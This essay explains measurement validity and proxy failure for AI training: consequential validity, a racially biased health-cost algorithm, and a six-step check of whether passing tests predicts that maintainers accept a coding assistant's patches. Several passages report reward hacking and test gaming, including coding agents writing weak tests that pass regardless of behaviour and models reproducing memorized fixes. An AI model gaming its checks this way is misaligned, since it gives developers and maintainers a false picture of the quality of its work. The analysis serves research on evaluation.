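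*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) supports the other side. The study gave 18 models two personality questionnaires and 11 related tests, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* describes the result as the first scientifically validated framework of its kind. According to Jung and colleagues, the study found high reliability and validity for eight of the models. But it produced variation by prompting the models to play different characters. A questionnaire may accurately track which character a prompt describes and still be useless for comparing two models that have no such prompt. The relativist can accept both sets of results because they concern different situations.

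None of these studies shows whether the questionnaires ever tracked behaviour or, if they did, when they stopped. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or race trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. If so, the questionnaires might have worked on the same models before that training, which would make their failure partly a Goodhart effect. Researchers could check this by testing models before and after safety training. Either way, the questionnaires were invalid from the start for a developer who uses them only on finished models.

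### Does it count if a proxy works by coincidence?

The relativist has to accept some odd proxies as valid. Suppose we have 100 irrelevant facts about each pupil in a class of 30, such as the last digit of their phone number. By chance, about three of these facts will have a correlation with comprehension stronger than 0.4, positive or negative. Within this class, those facts do help to rank the pupils by comprehension.

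On the causal account, which Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2009) also defend, a fact like someone's phone number is still an invalid measure of comprehension, because comprehension does not affect it.

Sühr and colleagues describe a similar coincidence in average personality scores. Many questionnaires reverse the scoring of about half their items. A model that chooses "agree a little" every time gets 4 out of 5 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. In one human sample, the averages on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. The model therefore appears to have a fairly normal human personality, although its answers don't depend on the questions.

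A relativist can reply that nobody needs a proxy for cases where they already know the goal's value. The school wants to use the proxy on next year's class, where the phone numbers will fail. This is a good reply, but in making it the relativist concedes that the school needs a reason to expect the relation to continue in a class it has not observed. The best reason is usually knowledge of what produces the relation.

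When we know what makes a proxy track its target, we still need to specify the range over which it is valid. A mercury thermometer responds to temperature, but mercury freezes at about −39 °C, and readings below that are meaningless. Someone who knows how the thermometer works can predict this limit without testing the thermometer at that temperature.

The causal approach is more demanding when nobody knows whether the attribute exists. In *Measuring the non-existent*, Zhao proposes starting from the practical work of validation and assuming that an attribute exists only when that assumption is scientifically useful. A researcher could then develop a measure of a model's "caution" before settling whether caution is a single thing.

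On the relativist view, a designer has to record the situations where a proxy was checked and check it again whenever the population or the conditions change, but doesn't need to know why it works. On the causal view, the designer has to find out whether the attribute produces the scores before calling them a measurement. This takes longer, and it may not yet be possible for something like helpfulness.

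The two views lead to different advice about a proxy that correlates well with its target for unknown reasons, as many reward models do. The relativist's standard seems sufficient if the designer only wants to choose among cases like those already checked. But if the designer plans to optimize hard, the optimization will soon produce cases that nobody has checked, where the old correlation alone gives little reason to trust the proxy.

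## Do the effects of using a measure count towards its validity?

Suppose a school has an accurate reading test and sends the lowest scorers to a remedial class, where they learn less than they would have in their old one. Since the late 1980s, testing specialists have disagreed about whether such harm makes a test less valid or is a separate objection to how the school uses it. People often call the idea that effects count towards validity *consequential validity*.

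### Messick's table

Messick is the usual source of the idea that a measure's effects count towards its validity, although he refused to treat "consequential validity" as a separate type. He saw effects as one aspect of a single judgment of validity, which he set out in a two-by-two table. Each cell after the first adds something to construct validity.

| | Interpreting the scores | Using the scores |
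|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Construct validity | Construct validity, plus evidence that the scores are relevant to this purpose and worth their cost |
| Consequences | Construct validity, plus the values that the construct's name and theory imply | All of these, plus the social effects of testing |

For a reading test, the top row covers whether scores reflect comprehension and whether they help a school decide who needs extra lessons. The bottom row covers what the label "poor reader" implies about a child and what happens to the children who get it. In *Samuel Messick's Consequential Validity*, Orton initially describes the two rows as the factual and value-laden sides of testing. Testers had long accepted that their work involved values, but Messick made those values part of validity.

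For Messick, a bad effect of using a test counts against its validity only if the tester can trace it to construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. If a science exam has needlessly difficult wording, and some pupils who know the science lose places on a course because they read slowly, the exam has a validity problem. If an accurate exam shows that pupils from schools without laboratories know less science, and they lose places as a result, Messick would call this a problem of social policy. The harm may be equally great in both cases, so a tester has to find out what caused it.

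### Right concern, wrong concept?

In 1997 the journal *Educational Measurement: Issues and Practice* devoted an issue to the dispute. In *Consequential Validity: Right Concern—Wrong Concept*, James Popham agreed that testers should study the effects of tests, but wanted to keep "validity" for the accuracy of what people infer from scores. William Mehrens used the example of a man with a raised reading on a blood test for prostate cancer. Whether the reading indicates cancer is a separate question from whether the treatment that follows does any good.

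Cizek builds on this example and argues that no single judgment can cover both questions. Suppose a state requires pupils to pass a biology test before they can graduate, and more of them then drop out. The increase doesn't show whether the test covers the biology syllabus. Cizek wants testers to validate what the scores mean, then separately justify each use by looking at its effects, costs and fairness, and at the alternatives. Meaningful scores are necessary but not sufficient to justify basing a decision on a test. Cizek adds that nobody has produced the overall judgment that Messick's definition calls for.

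Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden exclude even more from validity. On their causal definition, a valid test can be biased or predict nothing well. The effects of using a score come after the score, so they cannot change what caused it.

Cizek allows one exception, from an experiment that the psychologist Robert Guion described in 1980. Men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line, and the experimenters judged their speed. The line was so close that the men, who on average have longer arms, were too cramped to work quickly. Their higher failure rate revealed that arm length was affecting what was meant to be a measure of packing speed. This is very similar to Messick's restriction, since in both accounts a bad effect matters to validity when it exposes a fault in the measure. But Cizek thinks such cases are rare, and that people who talk about consequential validity are usually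 referring to effects that have no bearing on what the scores mean.

In *Evaluating test validity*, which restates a position from the 1990s, Shepard (2016) argues that validity should include the effects of using a test. A test for diagnosing learning disabilities needs different questions from one for comparing school systems, so Shepard sees little sense in considering the purpose when designing a test but ignoring it when validating one. A purpose also usually includes a claim about benefits. For example, a college that uses an algebra test to send some students straight to calculus assumes that the remedial course would not also have helped those students. If it would have, the test is not valid for placing students, however well it measures algebra.

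Shepard also argues that testers cannot narrow the meaning of "validity" now, because courts and the public have learned to rely on the broad one. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to choose employees for better jobs. The tests excluded more Black employees, and the company had no evidence that scores were related to performance in those jobs. Evidence that the tests measured intelligence would not have been enough. Shepard says it would be a "bait-and-switch tactic" to tell a court that a test is valid while privately using a narrower definition.

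Shepard limits what counts towards validity, excluding the price of a test, for example, but including pupils' unfamiliarity with the computer they take it on. Shepard also considers Messick's table a mistake, because its rows and columns encourage people to separate things that Messick wanted to keep together. On the missing overall judgments, Shepard replies that they come from programmes of research, such as the many studies of the SAT, and not from a single publication.

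Cizek is right that the results of a remedial class are not evidence about what a reading score means. But a school that calls its test "valid for placing pupils" is making a claim that only those results can support. If the school made one claim about what the score means and a separate one about using it to place pupils, the two sides would agree about most cases. They would still disagree about which claim should be called "valid", which matters because the word carries authority.

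The professional standards are closer to Shepard's view. Three American organisations for education research, psychology and educational measurement publish them jointly. Under the 2014 edition, validity depends on how well theory and evidence support an interpretation of scores "for proposed uses of tests". The edition lists the consequences of testing as one of five sources of evidence. A presentation from NAGB, the board that oversees a national assessment of American pupils, calls this source the most controversial. It quotes the 1999 edition, which says that a fundamental purpose of validation is to show whether the expected benefits occur.

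In practice, few researchers check the effects of using a measure. According to *Consequences Validity Evidence* (2016), recent reviews of tests used in training health professionals found that only 5% to 20% of studies reported any evidence about consequences. Researchers also still disagree about whether consequences count towards validity. The Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* (2022) describes a conference session at which Cizek debated the people who wrote the validity chapter for the next edition of *Educational Measurement*, a standard handbook. One of them wrote that the role of consequences was still a particular point of disagreement.

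### One judgement or two

The next table applies the three positions to invented cases. The verdicts are inferences from what each writer says about similar ones.

| Case | Messick | Shepard | Cizek |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate reading test sends weak readers to a class where they learn less | Sound scores, but no evidence that they are useful for placement | Invalid for placement | Valid, but the use is unjustified |
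| An accurate test keeps many poorer pupils out of an advanced class because they read less well | A problem of social policy | Invalid for placement if those pupils would have gained as much from the class | Valid, but the use may be unfair |
| Teachers stop reading whole texts with pupils and drill the words on Test A, the vocabulary quiz | A validity problem, because the quiz leaves out texts | A validity problem | The lost reading counts against the use, and the inflated scores against validity |

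If effects count, the distortion that high stakes cause is a failure of validity, and may be one from the first day. Messick includes potential effects as well as actual ones, and Shepard advises testers to look for harms already known from similar tests. Research on high-stakes testing has repeatedly found that teachers shift lesson time towards what the test covers. A school that planned to publish class averages on Test A could therefore have foreseen the drilling, and the test would have been invalid for that use before anyone sat it. "Invalid from the start" and "broken by use" then become earlier and later stages of one judgment about whether a measure suits its use.

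A head teacher needs that judgment when deciding whether to adopt a test. It is less helpful for repairing one. Pupils can pass Test B without reading the passage, and calling both it and Test A "invalid" would hide that the two tests need different remedies.

If effects don't count, a measure can be valid and harmful to use. Goodhart failures still belong in the study of validity, because drilling the words on Test A changes what its scores mean as well as damaging pupils' reading. Only the damage to reading falls outside validity. Cizek accordingly counts test security procedures as evidence about what a test's scores mean.

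The separation is harder to maintain when people use a measure to change behaviour. *Consequential Validity and the Transformation of Tests* argues that when tests drive policy, their validity depends on whether they achieve what the policy intends. Its example is evaluating teachers by their pupils' scores, a use it says nobody has validated. If a government wants to know which teachers are effective, the effects of publishing the ratings are separate from the ratings' validity. But if it publishes them to improve teaching, the effects are direct evidence of whether the proxy serves that goal.

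### Equal scores, unequal illness

The best-known case of harmful effects exposing a bad proxy comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and hospitals treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need.

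The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

The algorithm predicted costs, as its makers had trained it to do. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also tended to have higher blood pressure and worse-controlled diabetes.

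The algorithm did not use race as an input. The gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Predicting costs more accurately would not help. As a simplified example, suppose each condition leads to $5,000 of care for a White patient and $4,000 for a Black patient. A perfect forecast would predict $20,000 for both a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five.

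To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could match this, because the simulation used patients' actual health instead of a forecast. The researchers therefore also trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only the *label*, the quantity the algorithm learns to predict.

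| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three performed reasonably well by the usual measures of accuracy, even on outcomes they were not trained to predict. But predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected.

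The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the company and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Unequal outcomes led the researchers to the fault, much as the men's failure rate did in the golf-ball experiment. The fault itself was the choice of label, which is a validity problem by Messick's standard as well as Shepard's, because differences in access to care are construct-irrelevant variance in a measure of need. Cizek could also accept the racial gap as evidence about what the scores meant.

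The new label is also a proxy. Patients who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed conditions, so counting diagnoses may still understate Black patients' needs. The hospital ultimately wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme, and changing the label did not test its assumption that these were the patients with the greatest needs.

### Was this reward hacking?

Laidlaw and colleagues cite Obermeyer's study as an example of real-world harm caused by reward hacking. The case meets the first condition of their definition, that the proxy and the goal correlate under some base policy, because sicker patients cost more on average.

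Whether it meets the second condition, that optimizing the proxy does worse than the base policy, depends on the goal and the base policy. About 1.3% of the sample enrolled in the programme. Filling the same number of places by lottery would reach about 1.3% of all active chronic conditions. In the simulations by Obermeyer and colleagues, selecting the patients with the highest predicted costs reached 4.7% of these conditions, and selecting those with the worst predicted health reached 7.6%. If the goal is to reach as much illness as possible, selecting on cost therefore beats a lottery and isn't reward hacking by this definition. The choices of the hospital's doctors would be a more realistic base policy, but the doctors had already seen the algorithm's scores, so we can't tell from their choices how they would have chosen without it.

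If the goal is to give equally sick patients an equal chance, a lottery does better than the algorithm. But the gap in spending was in the records before the algorithm ranked anyone, and neither patients nor doctors needed to game the scores to produce it. Optimization therefore did not break a relationship that had previously held. Cost was a useful but imperfect guide to need in general, but it was invalid from the start for comparing the needs of Black and White patients, and selecting patients by it turned that error into lost places. Calling this "reward hacking" is misleading, because readers may conclude that restraining the optimizer would have fixed the problem. With a less strict cut-off, the hospital would still have ranked Black patients below equally sick White ones.

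A Goodhart effect could develop later. The programme tends to increase spending on primary care, so enrolling a patient might raise the costs that the algorithm uses the following year. That would widen the gap between cost and need, but the gap in the study did not depend on this effect.

### Consequential validity in AI research

AI researchers took up the idea mainly through work on fairness. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, divide construct validity into seven aspects, the last of which is consequential validity. To assess it, developers ask how using a measure changes the world and whether they want to live in that world. They should not use a measure in settings where it would compromise values they want to uphold. Unlike Messick, Jacobs and Wallach don't require the harm to come from a fault in the measure.

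Most of their examples would meet the stricter condition anyway. Britain's Universal Credit system calculated people's monthly income by adding up the wages they received in a fixed one-month period. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. This loss is an effect of using the measure, and it happens because the figure for monthly income is wrong.

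Jacobs and Wallach also apply their scheme to the health-care algorithm.

| Aspect of validity | Problem with using cost to measure need |
|---|---|
| Content | Cost depends on access to care as well as on health |
| Discriminant | Scores are related to race in a way that differences in health do not explain |
| Predictive | Patients with equal predicted costs do not have equal health |
| Consequential | Using the scores makes racial differences in health worse |

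Only the last of these requires a judgment about effects. This counts against *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, which argues that a conventional check of construct or predictive validity would have approved the algorithm, and that only an ethical standard reveals the problem. The algorithm would have passed a check that compared predicted costs with actual costs. But comparing predicted costs with patients' health, which the hospital wanted to know about, reveals the fault without any ethical premise. Ethical concern is still a good reason to make that comparison separately for Black and White patients, because an average over all patients could easily hide the gap.

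In *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, Jacobs (2021) gives consequential validity a larger role. Jacobs argues that choosing a measure is often a hidden decision about how to govern people. For example, a company that measures the quality of its employees by their past salaries has decided to carry existing pay gaps between men and women into its promotions. People then act on the measure, which can change their behaviour and their idea of what a good employee is. Jacobs describes consequential validity as the part of validity that covers this feedback, and links it to Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and *washback*, the effect of tests on teaching.

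This is the fullest version of the view that effects count, and it treats Goodhart failures as failures of validity. It is useful because a measure can go on changing what it measures. But it gives very different failures the same name. Past salary was a poor measure of employees' quality before the company promoted anyone by it, whereas a test may have been sound before teachers started drilling students for it.

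*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the seven aspects from Jacobs and Wallach to language models that grade the output of other models. Developers also train models on such grades, so the effects of a bad grader can spread to those models. If the models become wordier, the grader may have scored long answers too highly from the beginning, or training may have produced a kind of padding that the grader had never been given. Developers can distinguish the two by having the grader score short and long answers of equal quality that people wrote before the training began.

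## How can a proxy be checked before anyone optimizes for it?

Developers can compare a grader's scores for short and long answers of equal quality, but this only tests for a fault they already suspect. Before optimizing for a proxy, a team also needs to find faults it hasn't thought of. It can do this in six steps, starting with the one that takes the least work.

| Step | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
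| 1. Define the goal and its parts | The proxy leaves out part of the goal, or people disagree about the goal |
| 2. State the claim that the score must support | The evidence supports only a narrower claim |
| 3. Compare the proxy with a criterion on a random sample | The proxy has no relation to the goal, or a weak or reversed one |
| 4. Look for other explanations of high scores | Something other than the goal produces the scores |
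| 5. Raise the proxy in several ways | Proxy and goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal |
| 6. Optimize a little and measure the goal again | The relationship fails among the highest scores |

Suppose a team is training a coding assistant to fix reported bugs in open-source software. The team wants patches (proposed code changes) that the project's maintainers would accept into the software. Asking maintainers is slow, so the team plans to reward the assistant whenever a patch passes the project's automated tests.

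### What counts as acceptable code

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from the social sciences that separates four levels of measurement. For the coding team, they could be:

1. The *background concept* is everything people mean by "good code".
2. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition. Here, a good patch fixes the reported bug, leaves the rest of the software working and follows the project's conventions.
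3. The *measurement instruments* are the tests, and the rule that a patch must pass all of them.
4. The *measurements* are the resulting passes and failures.

Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often build an instrument from a vague concept without first writing down a definition, which makes it hard to tell a bad definition from a bad instrument. Their running example is a measure of text that demeans social groups. People with disabilities might object that the definition omits calling them "inspirational". An audit might also find a bug that leaves one kind of insult out of the total, but fixing it would not fix the definition. A written definition also lets people who can't read the code join the argument about what to measure.

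The coding team can use the definition to find what its tests miss before anyone collects data. Tests can show whether the bug is gone and, if there are enough of them, whether anything else broke. They rarely show whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions. Bean and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers also begins with a definition, which helps prevent the habit Manheim describes of measuring whatever is easiest.

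### What passing the tests has to show

The same score can support one claim and not another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that solves International Math Olympiad problems. Solving them is reasonable evidence that the system can answer textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The paper recommends writing down the claim, deciding whether it concerns something observable or a construct, and then choosing evidence to match.

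| Claim about the coding assistant | Evidence the claim needs |
|---|---|
| It can pass tests like these | The tests cover the relevant cases, and the results hold in the conditions of use |
| Maintainers are more likely to accept its patches if they pass | Passing predicts acceptance |
| It is a good software engineer | A theory of what that involves, and suitable correlations with other measures |
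| Training it to pass more tests will lead maintainers to accept more of its patches | Passing predicts acceptance, and acceptance rises when somebody raises the pass rate |

The team needs evidence for the claim in the last row, but it could easily collect evidence for the prediction in the second row instead and believe it had finished.

### Asking the maintainers

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with maintainers' judgements on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the issues. To see how consistent such judgements are, METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. It did not tell them which patches came from AI. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches.

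On average, the AI models' test pass rate was 34.9 percentage points higher than the rate at which maintainers accepted their patches. Maintainers also rejected some human patches, and dividing the acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for this reduces the gap to 24.2 points. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, as the team's definition would predict, but others failed to fix the bug or broke other code. So the tests missed faults even in the parts of the goal they were supposed to cover.

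METR's figures also allow a rough estimate of the correlation between passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers. About 56% of the AI patches passed, and maintainers accepted about 37% of those. In a small check of patches that failed, covering 27 issues, METR found an acceptable patch for only one issue, or 4%. If that rate holds for all the failures, the correlation is about 0.4. Passing the tests was therefore a limited proxy, but not one that was invalid from the start. If training made every patch pass and changed nothing else, acceptance would rise from a little over 20% to only about 37%. Human patches reached 68%, although the people who wrote them had usually been able to revise them after feedback.

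The newest of the study's five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. METR also calculated its confidence intervals as if patches for the same issue were independent, which probably makes the results look more precise than they are.

A team that repeats the comparison should draw a random sample from all the patches its assistant currently writes, including those that fail. If maintainers see only the patches that pass, the proxy doesn't vary and the team can't calculate a correlation. Two maintainers should also review some of the same patches, because inconsistent verdicts make any proxy look worse. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluation Metrics* that the correlation between two measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the maintainers' verdicts have a reliability of 0.5 and the tests always give the same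 result, the correlation can't exceed √0.5, or about 0.71. An observed correlation of 0.4 would then correspond to about 0.57 with perfectly consistent verdicts.

### How many reviews are enough?

Statisticians usually calculate the sample size needed to detect a correlation r by converting r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)). In a sample of n cases, z has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(n − 3). For r = 0.3, z is about 0.31. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, z must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. This gives n = (2.80 ÷ 0.31)² + 3, or about 85.

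Estimating the correlation precisely takes many more than 85 cases. With 85, an estimate of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.48.

| True correlation | Cases for an 80% chance of detecting it | Cases to estimate it to within about 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 | 380 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 320 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 220 |

A proxy may have a statistically significant correlation with its target and still be too weak to optimize for, because significance only shows that the correlation is probably not zero. With 1,000 reviews, a correlation of 0.07 is significant but accounts for only half a percent of the variation in acceptance.

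Even a correlation of 0.3 guarantees little. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' inequality, optimization is guaranteed to help only if training achieves more than √(1 − r²) of the largest proxy gain possible for a given change in behaviour, where r is the correlation. That threshold is 95% for r = 0.3 and 44% for r = 0.9. The goal may well improve below the threshold, but the team would have to measure the goal to find out.

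The correlation may also come from differences between issues, as with shoe size across a school, because easy issues tend to produce patches that both pass the tests and please maintainers. Training often compares several attempts at one task, so the team needs to measure the correlation among patches for the same issue. It could use 320 reviews to cover four patches for each of 80 issues.

### Passing for the wrong reason

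A patch can pass because the tests check too little or because the assistant remembers the published fix, and a good patch can fail because the tests are too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports examples of memorized fixes and overly strict tests. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they tested for features that the description left out. The rate across all 500 problems is probably lower, because OpenAI chose ones that a strong model kept failing. But the audit gives reason to doubt the 4% figure for acceptable patches that fail, since METR did not choose those 27 issues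 at random.

OpenAI also found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some published fixes. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID. The coding team can run a similar partial-input test by hiding the bug report and checking whether the assistant still produces the fix.

To find tests that check too little, the team can break the code on purpose. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, runs an agent's tests on working code, then again after replacing the relevant code with a stub that does nothing. Tests that still pass are not testing that code. This check matters most if the assistant can write or edit the tests that determine its reward. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) studied 86,156 changes that five coding agents made to test files and found that 80.2% contained weak or no explicit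 checks of the code's behaviour. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software faster, found that most accepted fixes that included tests had tests that also passed on the old, slow code.

If the team adds a language model to grade style, it can check that grader by editing patches in ways that people agree make them better or worse. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests seven automated judges this way, using changes that human annotators had classified as better or worse.

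### Several ways to pass more tests

The team can deliberately raise the pass rate and have maintainers review the resulting patches. It could generate several patches per issue and pick the one that passes the most tests, instruct the assistant to make the tests pass by any means, or ask engineers to repair the patches that fail. Assigning issues at random to these methods, or to a comparison group whose patches are left unchanged, would keep easy issues from distorting the result. If maintainers accept more patches when engineers repair them but not when the assistant aims only to pass the tests, then passing is a sign of good work but a poor target for the assistant.

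A proxy that works under one optimization method may fail under another. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with an artificial example in which a model has five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates two rare, bad outputs. Selecting the output with the highest proxy score first raises the true reward to about 0.68 as the number of attempts grows, then lowers it towards 0.10. A more limited change to the model's behaviour, which can't concentrate on those two outputs, leaves the true reward at 0.60. But when a proxy overrates a common output, the same kind of limited change lowers the true reward to 0.04 while the proxy reward reaches 0.87. Limited optimization is therefore not safe for every proxy, much as a surrogate endpoint that works for one drug can fail for another.

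### A little optimization first

The cheapest way to apply weak optimization is best-of-n sampling with a small n, which requires no training. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show how to get more from the labels this requires. Suppose maintainers have reviewed K patches for each issue, and the team ranks them by proxy score from 1 (lowest) to K. If the team picks N of them at random and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it keeps the patch ranked j is

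C(j − 1, N − 1) ÷ C(K, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The team can therefore work out the effect of every N up to K without asking for more reviews.

In an invented example, a team ranks four patches per issue by the share of tests they pass, and maintainers review all four. Maintainers accept 10% of the lowest-ranked patches, 40% and 50% of those in the next two ranks, and 20% of the top-ranked patches. The top-ranked patches might do badly because some were written to satisfy particular tests.

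| Number of patches the team chooses from | Acceptance rate of the chosen patch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 4 | 20% |

The ranking is still positively correlated with acceptance across all four patches, so the comparison in step 3 would have missed the problem.

Gui and colleagues applied this analysis to 13 reward models on five tasks, with up to 32 answers to choose from. In six of the 65 combinations, all on the same programming task, answers in the top eighth of scores were less likely to be correct than the average answer. With one reward model, accuracy peaked with two answers to choose from and was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. Three others lowered accuracy even with two answers, and by 7.6 to 17.1 points with 32. Those three were invalid from the start for this task, whereas the first helped slightly before it failed. Such failures were rare, and ordinary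 ranking accuracy predicted them almost as well as the new analysis did, so a team with few labels should still start with a simple comparison.

A short training run provides a stronger test. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and measured its true accuracy at steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476. The proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. With so few questions, some of the fall could be chance, but the fully trained model was 43 percentage points less accurate than the original on 320 questions. A check at step 45 could have revealed the problem with less than a tenth of the training done.

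*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends remeasuring the relationship between proxy and quality after optimization, using the same reference and a statistical plan fixed in advance. The coding team should also track the acceptance rate, because once nearly every patch passes, range restriction will weaken the correlation even if maintainers like the patches more than before.

### If the goal can be measured, why use a proxy?

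This procedure requires observations of the goal. A team can often make a few hundred of them but still need a proxy for training, because it can't observe the goal at every step. If a review takes 20 minutes, 320 reviews take about 107 hours, but reviewing 100,000 patches during training would take more than 33,000 hours.

This answer fails when the goal takes too long to observe. A patch may make software harder to maintain in ways that nobody notices for years. The team could ask maintainers to predict the effect, but their prediction would be another proxy that nobody could check for years.

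Checking a proxy against reviews also fails when people disagree about the goal. Wallach and colleagues note that "mathematical reasoning" has several contested meanings, so designers have built benchmarks around different definitions. Collecting more reviews can't settle which definition is right. A team can only choose one, state which one it chose, and check the proxy against it.

A proxy is hardest to check when the evaluators can't judge the work. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that of 30 fixes maintainers had accepted that were meant to make software faster, nine produced no significant improvement or made it slower. The researchers could discover this by timing the software, but no such test exists for the long-term quality of a large system's design. Maintainers may judge that quality little better than the hurried raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment judged long passages.

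### After the proxy passes

Passing all six steps is evidence of validity only within the range that was checked. Wallach and colleagues say that developers must re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context. In METR's results, the adjusted gap between passing tests and acceptance was 18 points for the scikit-learn project but 43 for pytest, so a team that had checked its proxy only on scikit-learn would have been too optimistic about pytest.

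A small sample also provides little evidence about rare harms. If one patch in 1,000 opens a serious security hole, there is a 73% chance that 320 reviews will include no such patch.

Passing an early check also doesn't protect a proxy from later Goodhart effects. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a rubric as the proxy, then measured its quality on a separate, harder test. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the quality score peaked at 31.2%. Quality then fell while the proxy score kept rising, to 72%. A check at step 200 would have found nothing wrong. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of labelled answers can rule out a decline when the system chooses from a larger set. The team therefore has to keep sampling patches for review as training continues.

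If the proxy fails, the team may be able to improve it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark that tries to judge whether maintainers would merge a patch. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it combines hidden tests with a rubric that maintainers wrote, covering style and project conventions as well as behaviour. The team would need new reviews to check a revised proxy like this, because adjusting the proxy until it agreed with the original 320 reviews would be optimizing for that sample, and the agreement would no longer be good evidence.

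### Proposals for better evidence

Two proposals from 2026 would make parts of this procedure easier. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that anyone who publishes a benchmark score should also publish each item, the test conditions, and each model's response and its score. To show that this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items from 444 models. With such data, the coding team could find issues that even weak models pass, or that strong models fail for no obvious reason, and inspect their tests. The data would be less useful for step 3, because a record of which patches passed does not show which ones a maintainer would accept. Publishing items also makes it easier for developers to train on them, deliberately or not. The researchers consider this risk manageable, but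 SWE-bench Verified shows that it is real.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system and compare their performance with that of people without access. These trials can reveal effects that no benchmark score would show. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools slowed open-source developers down, at a time when leading models could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

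The guidelines call for a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 37% to 47%, the coding team would need about 380 independent patches in each group at the usual level and about 640 at the stricter one. A trial also needs a working assistant, and developers may replace the model before the trial ends. The team could run the trial on a briefly trained version of its assistant before committing to the full training run.
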